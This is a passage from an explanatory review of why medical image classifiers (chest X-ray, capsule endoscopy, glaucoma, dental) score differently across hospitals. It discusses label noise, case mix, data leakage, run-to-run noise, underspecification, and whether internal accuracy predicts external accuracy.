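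Cohen and colleagues began to suspect the labels when they tested a network trained on NIH X-rays on the Spanish PadChest images. Its AUCs were:

| Finding | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Unfamiliar equipment should make most findings harder to recognise, but here two became much easier. "Infiltration" is also a loose term that radiologists use for many kinds of hazy patch, so annotation shift would be likely to cause a large fall for that label. The table can't rule out case mix, however, since the Spanish patients with pneumonia may have been sicker. The claim that the images are not to blame is too strong as a general rule, because Jong and colleagues changed their classifiers' results by altering only the image processing.

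### Higher scores at another hospital

A classifier can score better on images from another dataset than on test images from the one it was trained on. Pooch and colleagues trained one network on each of four X-ray collections and tested each network on all four. The network trained on Stanford's CheXpert had a mean AUC of 0.804 on CheXpert's test set and 0.816 on PadChest's. For atelectasis, its AUC was 0.693 on CheXpert and between 0.757 and 0.785 on the other three collections.

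The other three networks also had their lowest atelectasis AUCs on CheXpert, so the difficulty is in that test set. The rule for uncertain findings may be partly responsible. If a radiologist wrote "possible atelectasis" but the label is negative, a network that detects it is scored as wrong. Pooch and colleagues describe their results mainly as a shift in the images, but they name label extraction as one possible cause. They also cite an inspection of NIH images in which the accuracy of the labels was 10% to 30% lower than first reported.

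Chapagai and colleagues, whose thresholds failed at Stanford, saw a larger rise when they tested their two NIH-trained networks on 3,000 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a dataset from two hospitals in Hanoi. Five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas the NIH labels came from reports. Across ten findings, the DenseNet-121's mean AUC rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, and the vision transformer's rose from 0.817 to 0.886. The researchers consider this consistent with cleaner labels. By the formula above, if the Hanoi labels were perfect, *e* and *f* at the NIH would have to add up to only 16% to explain the DenseNet-121's whole rise.

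Cleaner labels can't fully explain the results. Panels of radiologists also labelled the Stanford images, but the DenseNet-121's mean AUC fell there from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings that the two datasets share. The patients also differed. All the Hanoi X-rays were taken from back to front, the usual view for people who can stand. Among the Stanford X-rays with a recorded view, 84% were taken from front to back, which is common for patients in bed. The median age was 52 in Hanoi and 62 at Stanford, although both datasets recorded age for only some patients. The Hanoi test may therefore have had both better labels and patients who were easier to classify, and the study can't separate these effects.

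In each of these comparisons, the network's weights were the same on both test sets, so a change in score between hospitals doesn't by itself show whether the network learned something wrong or something general.

### Erosion, ulcer and erythema

The boundaries between the capsule endoscopy classes are especially uncertain. An erosion is a shallow break in the lining, and it can develop into an ulcer, which is deeper. Hanson and Jha note that the distinction may depend on the severity of the lesion, the quality of the frame, the reader's convention and what the neighbouring frames show. A classifier that processes one frame at a time can't use the neighbouring frames.

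*Analysis of Endoscopic Evaluation Reliability for Ulcerative Colitis in Histological Remission* measured agreement among 42 readers using kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.235 for erythema, 0.354 for erosions and 0.212 for ulceration. These were ordinary endoscopies of patients whose inflammation had subsided, so the signs were probably fainter than usual.

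Evidence from capsule endoscopy is more mixed. *Characterization of Mucosal Lesions in Crohn's Disease Scored With Capsule Endoscopy*, a review, found two studies of agreement between readers. In one, four readers agreed well on ulcers in 34 patients. In the other, of 25 patients, an expert and three other readers had slight to moderate agreement on erosions and on long, narrow ulcers. When readers looked at the same long, narrow ulcers twice, their two readings agreed well. A reader's personal rule for labeling lesions can therefore be quite stable, and a network trained on that reader's labels could learn it.

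"Normal" also means different things in the two datasets. In Kvasir-Capsule, the class covers normal, clean bowel lining. For Galar, Hanson and Jha counted a frame as normal if it came from the stomach, small bowel or colon and had no abnormality label. Since every Galar video shows disease somewhere, these frames may look less healthy than normal frames from other patients. Hanson and Jha also excluded Galar frames with more than one of the target labels, which probably removed some of the more complicated cases.

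This explanation could account for some of the reversal in the opening example. In Delhi, erosion and erythema together have only 66 test frames but make up a quarter of the macro F1 score, so a small difference in how readers separated the classes could change the score a lot. To check this without new training, Hanson and Jha could merge erythema, erosion and ulcer into one class by adding their probabilities, then score both versions of the network again. If flips and rotations no longer helped in Delhi while hurting on Galar, the boundaries between the three classes would be a likely cause.

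### A dataset where every network fails

Some labels may have little connection to anything in the image. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The disc has a hollow called the cup, which widens as nerve fibres die, so a high cup-to-disc ratio is a warning sign.

Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained 45 networks on three collections of eye photographs and tested them all on a fourth, G1020, which has 296 images labelled glaucoma and 724 labelled normal. The AUCs on G1020 ranged from 0.458 to 0.529, with a mean of 0.493. The same networks averaged about 0.70 on the other datasets they had not been trained on.

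A difference in cameras can't be the only cause, because networks trained on G1020 images reached a mean AUC of just 0.523 on held-out images from the same dataset. The vertical cup-to-disc ratio, which the researchers calculated from outlines supplied with the dataset, averaged 0.469 in the glaucoma images and 0.461 in the normal ones. It gave an AUC of 0.526 when used alone to identify glaucoma.

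Rahman and colleagues don't claim the labels are wrong. The diagnoses may depend on information that isn't visible at the disc, such as the result of a visual field test. The researchers' cropping may also be at fault, since it left the disc smaller in the G1020 images than in two of the other collections, and they didn't try the uncropped photographs. The held-out test had only 44 glaucoma images, and single runs scored between 0.433 and 0.617.

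Whatever the cause, G1020 prepared in this way can't show whether a training change works. Five changes to the colour treatment all left the AUC between 0.492 and 0.502, though some of them helped on the other datasets. A developer who used G1020 as the only external test would have concluded that none of them helped on external data.

### Dental work in Berlin and Lucknow

A study of dental X-rays comes closer to isolating the patients, because the same labelling procedure covered both hospitals. Krois, Garcia Cantu and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis*, trained networks to mark apical lesions, areas of disease around the tip of a tooth's root. Four dental specialists marked every image and a more experienced one reviewed their work. The networks classified each pixel, so the F1 score here compares marked areas, in percent:

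| Training images | F1 in Berlin | F1 in Lucknow |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from Berlin | 54.1 | 32.7 |
| 500 from Lucknow | 50.9 | 46.1 |

Training on Lucknow images instead of Berlin ones improved results at one hospital and worsened them at the other. The networks trained on Lucknow images also scored higher on Berlin images than on Lucknow ones.

The Lucknow images were brighter and had more contrast, but adjusting the Berlin training images to match did not improve F1 in Lucknow, and sensitivity fell slightly at both hospitals. Dental work mattered more. Root-canal fillings appeared in 78% of the Berlin training images and 28% of the Lucknow ones. The Berlin-trained networks scored 42.7 on 30 Lucknow images that showed root-canal fillings and other dental work, and 25.8 on 30 that showed none.

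Krois and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to use fillings as a cue for lesions. This shortcut would have failed in Lucknow because fewer patients there had had dental treatment. Alternatively, lesions beside treated teeth might be easier to see. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the equipment either, because X-ray machines differ in more than brightness and contrast.

### Are label differences part of real use?

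One reply to this explanation is that a hospital must use the classifier on its own patients and by its own definitions, so it matters little to the hospital whether a loss comes from the labels or the network. Hanson and Jha list labelling policies among the differences that a classifier must withstand in clinical use. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to external testing, advises researchers to test a model in the population and setting where they plan to use it.

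The reply is convincing for case mix. If a clinic sees mostly subtle lesions, a classifier that misses them is a poor choice for that clinic, however well it does on advanced ones. The reply also holds for definitions that guide treatment. If doctors treat ulcers but only monitor erosions, a network that separates the two differently will lead to the wrong care.

This argument is much weaker for errors made by a program that searches reports. Doctors treat patients based on the report itself, not the label a program later extracted from it. A training change that lowers the score against such labels may still help the classifier find more disease.

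A common remedy, suggested by Pooch and colleagues, is to adapt a trained network with a small set of images from the place that will use it. But if a program extracted the labels for those images from reports, the network may learn the program's errors, and its local score would rise without any improvement in diagnosis. To detect this, a hospital would need some test images that its own doctors had labelled using the definitions they apply to patients.

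## Fifth explanation: the gain was chance, leakage or selection

A fifth, more sceptical explanation is that the gain at the source hospital was often not real, whereas the first four assume it was. A classifier's score depends partly on chance, through which images ended up in the test set and the random choices made during training. It also depends on whether the test images were really new to the classifier, and on how many variants the developer tried before reporting one.

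A training change with no real effect will still move a model's score slightly up or down by chance, and developers mostly publish the changes that raised it. A second test set brings new chance variation, so the same change will appear to help about half the time and to hurt the other half. Reversals would therefore be common even if every hospital had the same cameras, patients and labels.

### How often chance could explain a claim

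Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated how often published improvements could be due to chance. They reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing, 126 of them about classification. In more than 80% of the papers, researchers claimed that their new method beat the others, but only 13% of the classification papers included a significance test. The median lead over the runner-up was 0.01 in accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

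Their method starts from the images on which the two best classifiers disagree, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. Suppose classifier A is right on 75% of 500 images, classifier B is right on 74%, and both are right on 67%. Then A alone is right on 40 images and B alone on 35, and the claim that A is better depends on that difference. The researchers treat the true shares behind these two counts as unknown and start with no preference for any value. They then draw many plausible pairs of shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of shares that add up to one. The probability of a false claim is the fraction of draws in which B is at least as good as A, about 28% here. It can never exceed 50%, because A did better on the images in the test.

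With 4,000 images and the same percentages, the counts become 320 and 280, and the probability falls to about 5%. This agrees with the team's simulations, in which a lead of 0.01 needed a test set at least eight times the usual size.

Only 43 of the classification papers gave enough detail for the calculation. In 86% of them the probability of a false claim exceeded 5%, and in 58% it exceeded 30%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the claims were false, rather than 86%.

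Papers rarely report how often two classifiers are both right, so Christodoulou and colleagues took the 67% from their own tests of five networks on 12 medical tasks. Their conclusions held when they used lower and higher values from the same tests. In other ways the calculation favors the papers. It accounts for chance in the choice of test images but not in training, treats every image as independent, and leaves out any variants that a paper's researchers tried and dropped.

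### Run-to-run noise in the opening case

The scores in the flips-and-rotations case come from single training runs. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training images. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the score varies because of these choices alone.

Hanson and Jha did this for two of their networks, with three seeds each, on three test sets. The standard deviation of macro F1 ranged from 0.0060 to 0.0121 and averaged 0.0092. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.013. The gain of 0.090 in Delhi is about seven times that, while the loss of 0.012 on Galar is about one standard deviation. If flips and rotations had no effect on Galar, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear in roughly one comparison in three.

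This estimate of the noise is uncertain because Hanson and Jha measured it on a CAFormer and on a Swin network that takes larger images than the one in the opening case. Regmi and Jha trained 19 networks three times each on Kvasir-Capsule, which gives another estimate. Their SwinV1, which is the same size as the network in the opening case, had a standard deviation of 0.016 in macro F1 on the Delhi images, so the Delhi gain is about four times the noise. Their least stable network had a standard deviation of 0.031, which would make the gain only twice the noise.

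Neither yardstick accounts for the choice of test images. Both versions of the network were tested on the same Delhi frames, so a generally easy or hard set would affect them alike. But erythema counts for an eighth of the macro F1 score and has only 17 frames. If most of those frames came from two or three patients, much of the gain could depend on how those patients' bowels happened to look.

The colour experiments look different against the same noise. The table shows the change in macro F1 from adding each kind of distortion.

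| Distortion added in training | Delhi | Galar |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotations (Swin) | +0.090 | −0.012 |
| Each colour channel separately (CAFormer) | −0.021 | +0.023 |
| Mixture of colour changes (CAFormer) | −0.039 | +0.004 |
| Colour of the whole image (CAFormer) | −0.048 | +0.004 |

All four rows are nominally reversals, but in three of them the Galar figure is no larger than the noise. It is safer to describe those three as showing a clear effect in Delhi and no measurable effect in Germany. The three CAFormer rows also share a single baseline run, so if that run was lucky in Delhi, all three colour changes look worse there than they were.

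More training runs would help show whether flips and rotations really hurt performance on Galar. With a standard deviation of 0.0092 per run, Hanson and Jha would need about nine runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a true loss of 0.012.

### Fifty frames of one ulcer

A capsule that drifts slowly past an ulcer may film it in 50 frames, all under the same light and often behind the same bubbles. A network that recognises the ulcer in one frame will usually recognise it in the rest, so the 50 frames provide little more evidence than one.

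Statisticians have a formula for this. If a test set has *n* frames, with *m* from each video, and the results for two frames of one video have a correlation of *r*, the set is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent frames. With 500 frames from ten videos and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 20. A calculation that treats the 500 as independent will therefore find far too many gains convincing.

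Leakage makes the problem worse when a developer splits video frames at random, because frame 1,000 of a video may go into the training set and frame 1,001 into the test set. The network can then classify the second frame correctly by recognising the scene, even if it cannot recognise an ulcer in another patient. A training change that encourages memorising, such as more epochs or less image distortion, would raise the score on this test and lower it at any other hospital.

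The public data of the CV2024 competition have this flaw. In *ReuScope*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the 37,607 training frames with the 16,132 validation frames that the organisers supplied for internal assessment. All 41 videos that supplied the Kvasir-Capsule frames appear in both sets. For a typical validation frame from these videos, the nearest training frame is the next one in the list. The lead organiser confirmed to the team that the split ignored which video a frame came from. The organisers had looked for similar consecutive frames by eye and removed one of each pair, but had not checked for identical files.

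Choi and colleagues found 216 groups of identical files that appear in both the training and validation sets. In 177 of these groups, all from SEE-AI, the training and validation copies have different labels, so a network that memorized the training image and its label would get the validation image wrong.

None of this directly affects the opening case. Hanson and Jha scored their networks on the competition's separate Delhi test set and on Galar. Choi and colleagues found no file in the Delhi set identical to a training file, but they couldn't rule out that some patients supplied frames to both the Delhi and training sets.

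### The official split of Kvasir-Capsule

Researchers who work with Kvasir-Capsule have known about the danger for years and have relied on the dataset's official split of the frames into two halves, which Smedsrud and colleagues described as sharing no video. *Local Lesion Generation is Effective for Capsule Endoscopy Image Data Augmentation* (2024) adopts the split for that reason, and *Enhanced Anomaly Detection for Capsule Endoscopy Using Ensemble Learning Strategies* (2025) compares its results only with work that used the official split or separated the patients in some other way. *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning for Domain-specific Gastrointestinal Disease Recognition* (2026) instead describes splitting the data by video into training, validation and test sets.

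Regmi and Jha found that seven videos appear in both official halves and supply about 22% of the test frames. Choi and colleagues independently found the same seven. They also found that no video has frames of the same class in both halves, and that a video's frames in one half are always at least 201 frames away from its frames in the other. The overlap is therefore much milder than in the CV2024 data.

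The shared videos may even have lowered scores. Removing the seven videos from the test set raised the MCC of all 19 networks when Regmi and Jha had tuned them on randomly chosen frames, and of 17 when they had tuned them on whole videos. A shared video always has one class in training and another in the test set, so a network that had learned to link the video's appearance to its training class would misclassify its test frames. But removing the videos also changed the mix of classes, and macro F1 fell for most of the networks.

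A more serious weakness is that the rare classes come from very few videos. In the official training half, the frames of fresh blood, erythema, lymphangiectasia and ulcers each come from a single video, and those of foreign bodies come from two. A network trained on this half therefore learns what an ulcer looks like from one patient. If the developer sets that video aside for tuning, no ulcers are left to train on.

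Regmi and Jha tuned every network in two ways. In one they split the training half at random by frame, so neighbouring frames fell on both sides. In the other they kept each video whole, with 15 videos for training and four for tuning. They had to leave the five rarest classes out of the second tuning set, which therefore covered only six of the 11 classes. The tuning set decided when training stopped and which version of the weights they kept. The MCCs of five of the networks were:

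| Network | All test frames, tuned by frame | All test frames, tuned by video | New videos only, tuned by frame | New videos only, tuned by video | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMSNet | 0.442 | 0.426 | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.137 |
| MaxViT | 0.398 | 0.452 | 0.423 | 0.456 | 0.195 |
| DINOv3 | 0.407 | 0.307 | 0.487 | 0.378 | 0.167 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.422 | 0.385 | 0.207 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.419 | 0.397 | 0.133 |

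DMSNet is Regmi and Jha's own design. It came first on the full test set when they tuned by frame, MaxViT came first when they tuned by video, and DINOv3 came first when they tuned by frame and tested only on new videos. The winner would therefore have depended on which of these comparisons a paper reported. Some of the change in ranking is noise. DMSNet's lead of 0.025 over SwinV1, the runner-up in the first comparison, is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of about 0.02 between runs of either network.

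Comparing DMSNet with EfficientNetV2-S comes closest to testing a training change, because DMSNet is EfficientNetV2-S with four additions. One combines features from different depths, one adapts to irregular outlines, one emphasises edges and one suppresses less useful features. DMSNet beat the plain network by 0.037 to 0.057 in all four home columns. These columns overlap, since they reuse the same test frames and only two sets of training runs, but the consistency suggests a real gain at home. In Delhi the difference was 0.004, and DMSNet came tenth of the 19 networks.

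Regmi and Jha also removed the additions one at a time, and each removal lowered the average MCC. Removing the feature-combining step lowered it from 0.442 to 0.437, but single runs varied by 0.015 to 0.025. Even the largest fall, to 0.401, is not much greater than the run-to-run variation of about 0.04 in that version. Three runs per version are too few to show which of the four additions, if any, caused the gain.

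### More videos, same number of frames

If frames from one video are nearly repeats, adding videos to a training set should help more than adding frames. Regmi and Jha tested this by taking at most 200 training frames per class from at most one, two, four or eight videos. The training sets with limits of four and eight videos both had 2,010 frames, so only the number of videos differed.

Moving from four videos to eight raised the MCC of 17 of the 19 networks, and the average gain across all 19 was 0.048. DMSNet went from 0.201 to 0.290 and MaxViT from 0.245 to 0.311, while DeiT and SwinV2 fell by no more than 0.002. Only five of the 11 classes have more than four videos, so the whole improvement came from adding videos to those five. The count of 17 out of 19 somewhat overstates the evidence, because a lucky sample would have helped most of the networks at once if they all used the same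 three random samples of videos.

Choi and colleagues trained a network on half the frames of the official training set (11,528) and then on all of them (23,061), and balanced accuracy stayed at about 0.23 to 0.24. They had only two runs at each size, so they could have missed a small benefit from the extra frames.

Collecting more frames from the same few patients is therefore unlikely to improve a classifier's performance much at other hospitals. The number of videos or patients is a better guide than the number of images to how much a network can learn from a dataset.

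### Choosing the winner on the test set

Developers usually test more than one change. Suppose someone tries 20 changes that have no effect, training each once and scoring each on the same test set. With a standard deviation of 0.0092 between runs, the best of the 20 will score about 0.017 above their true level on average, and the best of 100 about 0.023. Both exceed the median lead of 0.01 in the MICCAI papers, although the measures differ. Christodoulou and colleagues name repeated testing on one test set and leakage as major causes of false claims.

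The selected change will then show a smaller gain on a new test set, because its first score included the luck that got it selected and the second doesn't. The same would happen on new images from the source hospital, so this effect doesn't depend on moving to a new hospital.

Selection can also happen inside a single training run. Choi and colleagues divided the Kvasir-Capsule videos into five groups, trained on four and evaluated on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. They recorded balanced accuracy after the last epoch and at the epoch that scored highest on the evaluation frames. Balanced accuracy at the highest-scoring epoch was higher by 0.008 to 0.070, or 0.03 on average, with no change to the training method. A developer who compares a new method at its best epoch with an old one at its last epoch could therefore see a gain of this size even if the new method is no better.

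Public competitions can have the same problem. One CV2024 entry scored a perfect 1.0 on the public validation frames. Choi and colleagues note that a classifier trained on those frames could produce such a score, and that the rules allowed teams to train on them for the final test. The score therefore doesn't show that the team cheated or that its classifier was good.

### Equal at home, different elsewhere

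Chance differences between training runs can affect a classifier's performance more at a new hospital than at the one that supplied its training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many classifiers that score equally well on held-out images from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other images.

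This differs from the usual account of a shortcut, in which every training run learns the same hospital mark and fails in the same way. In an underspecified problem, several features predict the label about equally well in the source dataset, so the random starting point determines which ones the model uses. One run may rely mainly on texture and another on colour, yet both get the same score on the internal test.

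D'Amour and colleagues showed this with a classifier for diabetic eye disease. They trained it ten times on photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random starting values in the final stage of training. The ten versions' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Small test sets give noisier scores, and the unfamiliar camera had only 287 images against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for this (*p* = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates of disease) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

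Their evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten versions of a skin classifier varied in accuracy within particular skin types, but only one of the four groups they tested showed more variation than sampling noise would produce, and not by much (*p* = 0.03).

The clearest demonstration uses everyday photographs. Fifty ResNet-50 models, identical except for the random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones, so choosing the model that did best on ordinary images would not have helped on the pixelated ones.

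A training change that improves the average score at two hospitals can therefore appear to help at one and hurt at the other. Suppose a change adds 0.01 to the average score at both hospitals, and scores from single training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.005 at the first hospital and 0.02 at the second. A developer who trains each version once will see a gain at the first hospital about 92% of the time and a loss at the second more than a third of the time.

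The capsule endoscopy networks show this pattern weakly. Across Regmi and Jha's 19 networks, the standard deviation of MCC between runs averaged 0.018 on the Kvasir-Capsule test and 0.026 on the Delhi images, although the scores were much lower on the Delhi images. The Delhi set also has few diseased frames, which makes its scores noisier for any network.

### Changes too large to be luck

Chance differences between training runs can't explain the general fall in scores between datasets. Hanson and Jha's Swin network for larger images averaged a macro F1 of 0.312 over its runs on Kvasir-Capsule and 0.190 on the Delhi data, a fall about 13 times the typical standard deviation between runs. But this fall doesn't show that any training change helps on one dataset and hurts on the other.

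Choi and colleagues produced a reversal that persisted when they repeated the training. They trained DINOv2, a large network pretrained on general images, ten times on each of several selections from the CV2024 training frames. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the network gets right, averaged over the ten classes. The Delhi column comes from a separate set of ten runs per row.

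| Training frames | Public validation | Validation frames not from Kvasir-Capsule | Delhi test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37,607 | 0.825 | 0.745 | 0.280 |
| Random 10,596 | 0.779 | 0.695 | 0.279 |
| The 10,596 not from Kvasir-Capsule | 0.611 | 0.757 | 0.269 |

The last two rows have the same number of frames. Leaving out Kvasir-Capsule lowered the score on public validation by 0.168 and raised it by 0.062 on the frames from other sources. The 95% intervals over the ten paired runs were about ±0.01 or narrower. A ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-Tiny showed the same reversal. The reversal is less robust when the comparison is with training on all the frames. On the frames from other sources, the network trained without Kvasir-Capsule then gained slightly in balanced accuracy but lost slightly in plain accuracy and AUC.

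Leakage probably explains part of the loss on public validation, where 72% of the frames come from videos that also supplied training frames. But removing Kvasir-Capsule also left the network with only 66 images of ulcers, and the share of ulcers it found on public validation fell from 98% to 10%, so Choi and colleagues don't treat the whole loss as a measure of inflated scores. In a separate experiment, they removed the training frames that closely matched some of the validation frames, then removed either the neighbours of those matches or the same number of distant frames. The network's confidence in the right answer on those validation frames differed by less than half a percentage point between the two cases.

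A much smaller change to the data also produced a reversal. Choi and colleagues took a training set of 10,596 frames, replaced its 66 Kvasir-Capsule ulcers with 66 ulcers from Delhi, and changed nothing else. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.069 on public validation and rose by 0.098 on the frames from other sources, where every ulcer comes from Delhi. The source of the training ulcers affected the results far more than random variation between runs did.

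These intervals describe variation between runs on fixed lists of images, so they don't show how the results would change with other patients. A developer who trusted public validation would have kept the Kvasir-Capsule frames for a gain of 0.17 or more. On one new test set, from Delhi, the difference in balanced accuracy was too small to distinguish from noise, and in all ten paired runs the network trained without those frames had a higher AUC than the one trained on everything.

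## Does a better result on one dataset predict a better result on another?

Developers who keep the version of a classifier that scores highest on the internal test assume that it will also score highest at other hospitals. Researchers have tested this assumption by training many classifiers on one dataset, scoring each on an internal and an external test, and checking whether the two scores rise together. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that they usually do, often so closely that one score predicts the other. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* where the external score falls as the internal score rises. Neither group found a dependable positive link in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals.

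### Thousands of models close to a line

Miller and colleagues trained about 3,000 models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours (which gives an image the label of the training images most like it) to large neural networks. The models also differed in size, training time, number of training images and random seed. The researchers plotted each model as a point, with internal accuracy on the horizontal axis and external accuracy on the vertical axis.

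They converted both accuracies to probits. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the points lay close to a straight line for many pairs of datasets. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in external scores that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

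| Training images | External test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | New set collected in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | New set collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

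Training for longer, changing the settings or adding images from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it. If medical datasets behaved like this, a training change that helped on the internal test would help on the external one too, and reversals would come only from noise.

Miller and colleagues also propose a mathematical account of the line. The images of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. A new dataset multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and moves their centres in a random direction. For classifiers that draw a straight boundary between the classes, they prove that with many features

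probit of external accuracy ≈ (α / γ) × probit of internal accuracy

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an internal accuracy of 90% gives an external accuracy of 81.5%, and 95% gives 87.5%. The proof requires the random direction to be independent of what the classifiers learned. A hospital shortcut breaks that condition because the mark the classifiers rely on is what changes at the new hospital.

### The exception was a medical dataset

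In Camelyon17, a classifier decides whether a small square of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. The training set has 302,436 squares from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the internal test has 33,560 more squares from the same 30 slides. The external test has 85,054 squares from ten slides at another hospital, where staff stained and imaged the tissue differently.

Among models with an internal accuracy of 95%, external accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. The range stayed wide when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Pretraining on everyday photographs did not strengthen the link between internal and external accuracy. Strong augmentation narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

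The test sets may be partly responsible. The internal test set shares its slides with the training set, which is a form of leakage. The external test set comes from ten slides, however many squares are cut from them. The researchers imitated this lack of variety with everyday photographs by filling a test set with distorted copies of a few images. External scores then varied far more than when they filled the training set with copies.

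Camelyon17, the only medical dataset in the study by Miller and colleagues, was an exception to the linear trend they report. They do cite other researchers' work on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) that found similar linear trends.

### Following one network through its training

Teney and colleagues started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the Camelyon17 benchmark team had trained, each with a different seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network for one to ten epochs, with ten seeds for each number of epochs, which gave 1,000 models. When they plotted each network's models separately, more epochs raised internal accuracy slightly and lowered external accuracy in nearly every plot.

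The internal accuracies covered only a narrow range, so the researchers also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that grows when two layers' outputs respond strongly to the same features. The resulting models covered a much wider range. Across these models, external accuracy rose with internal accuracy to a peak, then fell as internal accuracy kept rising.

The choice of models can hide a fall in external accuracy that accompanies a gain in internal accuracy. Suppose ten networks have external accuracies between 60% and 90%, and between the first and tenth epochs each loses two percentage points externally while gaining a fraction of a point internally. A plot of only the tenth-epoch models will show ten dots with nearly the same internal accuracy and very different external accuracies. When Teney and colleagues plotted only their ten-epoch models, with all the networks together,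 they saw a vertical stripe instead of the decline. Discarding every model with less than the best internal score has the same effect, because it removes models that have lower internal accuracy but higher external accuracy.

The evidence is limited, partly because retraining a last layer is a small part of what developers do and few would use the similarity penalty. With ordinary training methods, the team found inverse relations to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, but the clearest came from scientific papers and bird photographs, not medicine. The team also says it cannot estimate how common the pattern is. The trade-off on Camelyon17 can be avoided, since other researchers have beaten these models on both tests by building extra knowledge of the task into their methods.

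### Averages that hide a reversal

More recent work suggests that a positive link between internal and external accuracy can also come from mixing different kinds of external image. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches an external test set for groups of images on which models with higher internal accuracy do worse. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, each with a recognisable theme and some making up more than half of the test set. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the team set aside the images that models most often got wrong, so that they would not mistake difficult images for evidence of a shortcut.

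A network may use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung, which could make it more accurate overall but less accurate on untreated patients. Suppose network B relies on drains more than network A does. On 700 external X-rays where drains appear with collapsed lungs, as they usually do, A is right 85% of the time and B 91%. On 300 where they don't, such as those of untreated patients, A is right 60% of the time and B 50%. B is right more often overall, 78.7% to 77.5%, but a hospital that wants to find untreated patients should choose A.

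*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a clean line are poor tests of shortcuts, because their external images do not include the changes that make a shortcut harmful. If that is right, the high R² values in the table above are weak evidence that a better result will carry over to a hospital where such a change has happened.

### Eleven networks on three capsule datasets

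Hanson and Jha tested whether the ranking of networks on one capsule endoscopy dataset holds on others. They trained 11 networks that had been pretrained on general images: two ResNets, DenseNet-161, EfficientNetV2-S, ConvNeXt-Base, FocalNet-Base, CAFormer-S18, MaxViT-Base, Swin-B and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. All were trained the same way, for 25 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy, no augmentation and no extra weight for rare classes, except that some used a different input image size.

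The researchers trained each network on one official half of Kvasir-Capsule and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. They ranked the networks by the average of the two internal macro F1 scores. They also tested the same networks, without further training, on the CV2024 test images from Delhi and on the 3,560 Galar frames.

As before, Hanson and Jha counted only the eight shared classes, rescaling each network's scores for those classes to sum to 1. For example, a network might give a frame 0.50 for an obscured view, 0.30 for normal and 0.20 for ulcer. An obscured view is not one of the eight classes, so the rescaled scores are 0.60 for normal and 0.40 for ulcer, and the answer is "normal". This restriction barely changed the order of the networks on Kvasir-Capsule.

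To compare two rankings they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. For *n* networks, with *d* the difference between a network's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-Capsule and Galar | 0.700 | 0.016 |
| Kvasir-Capsule and CV2024 | 0.191 | 0.574 |
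| CV2024 and Galar | 0.264 | 0.433 |
| The two halves of Kvasir-Capsule | 0.573 | 0.07 |

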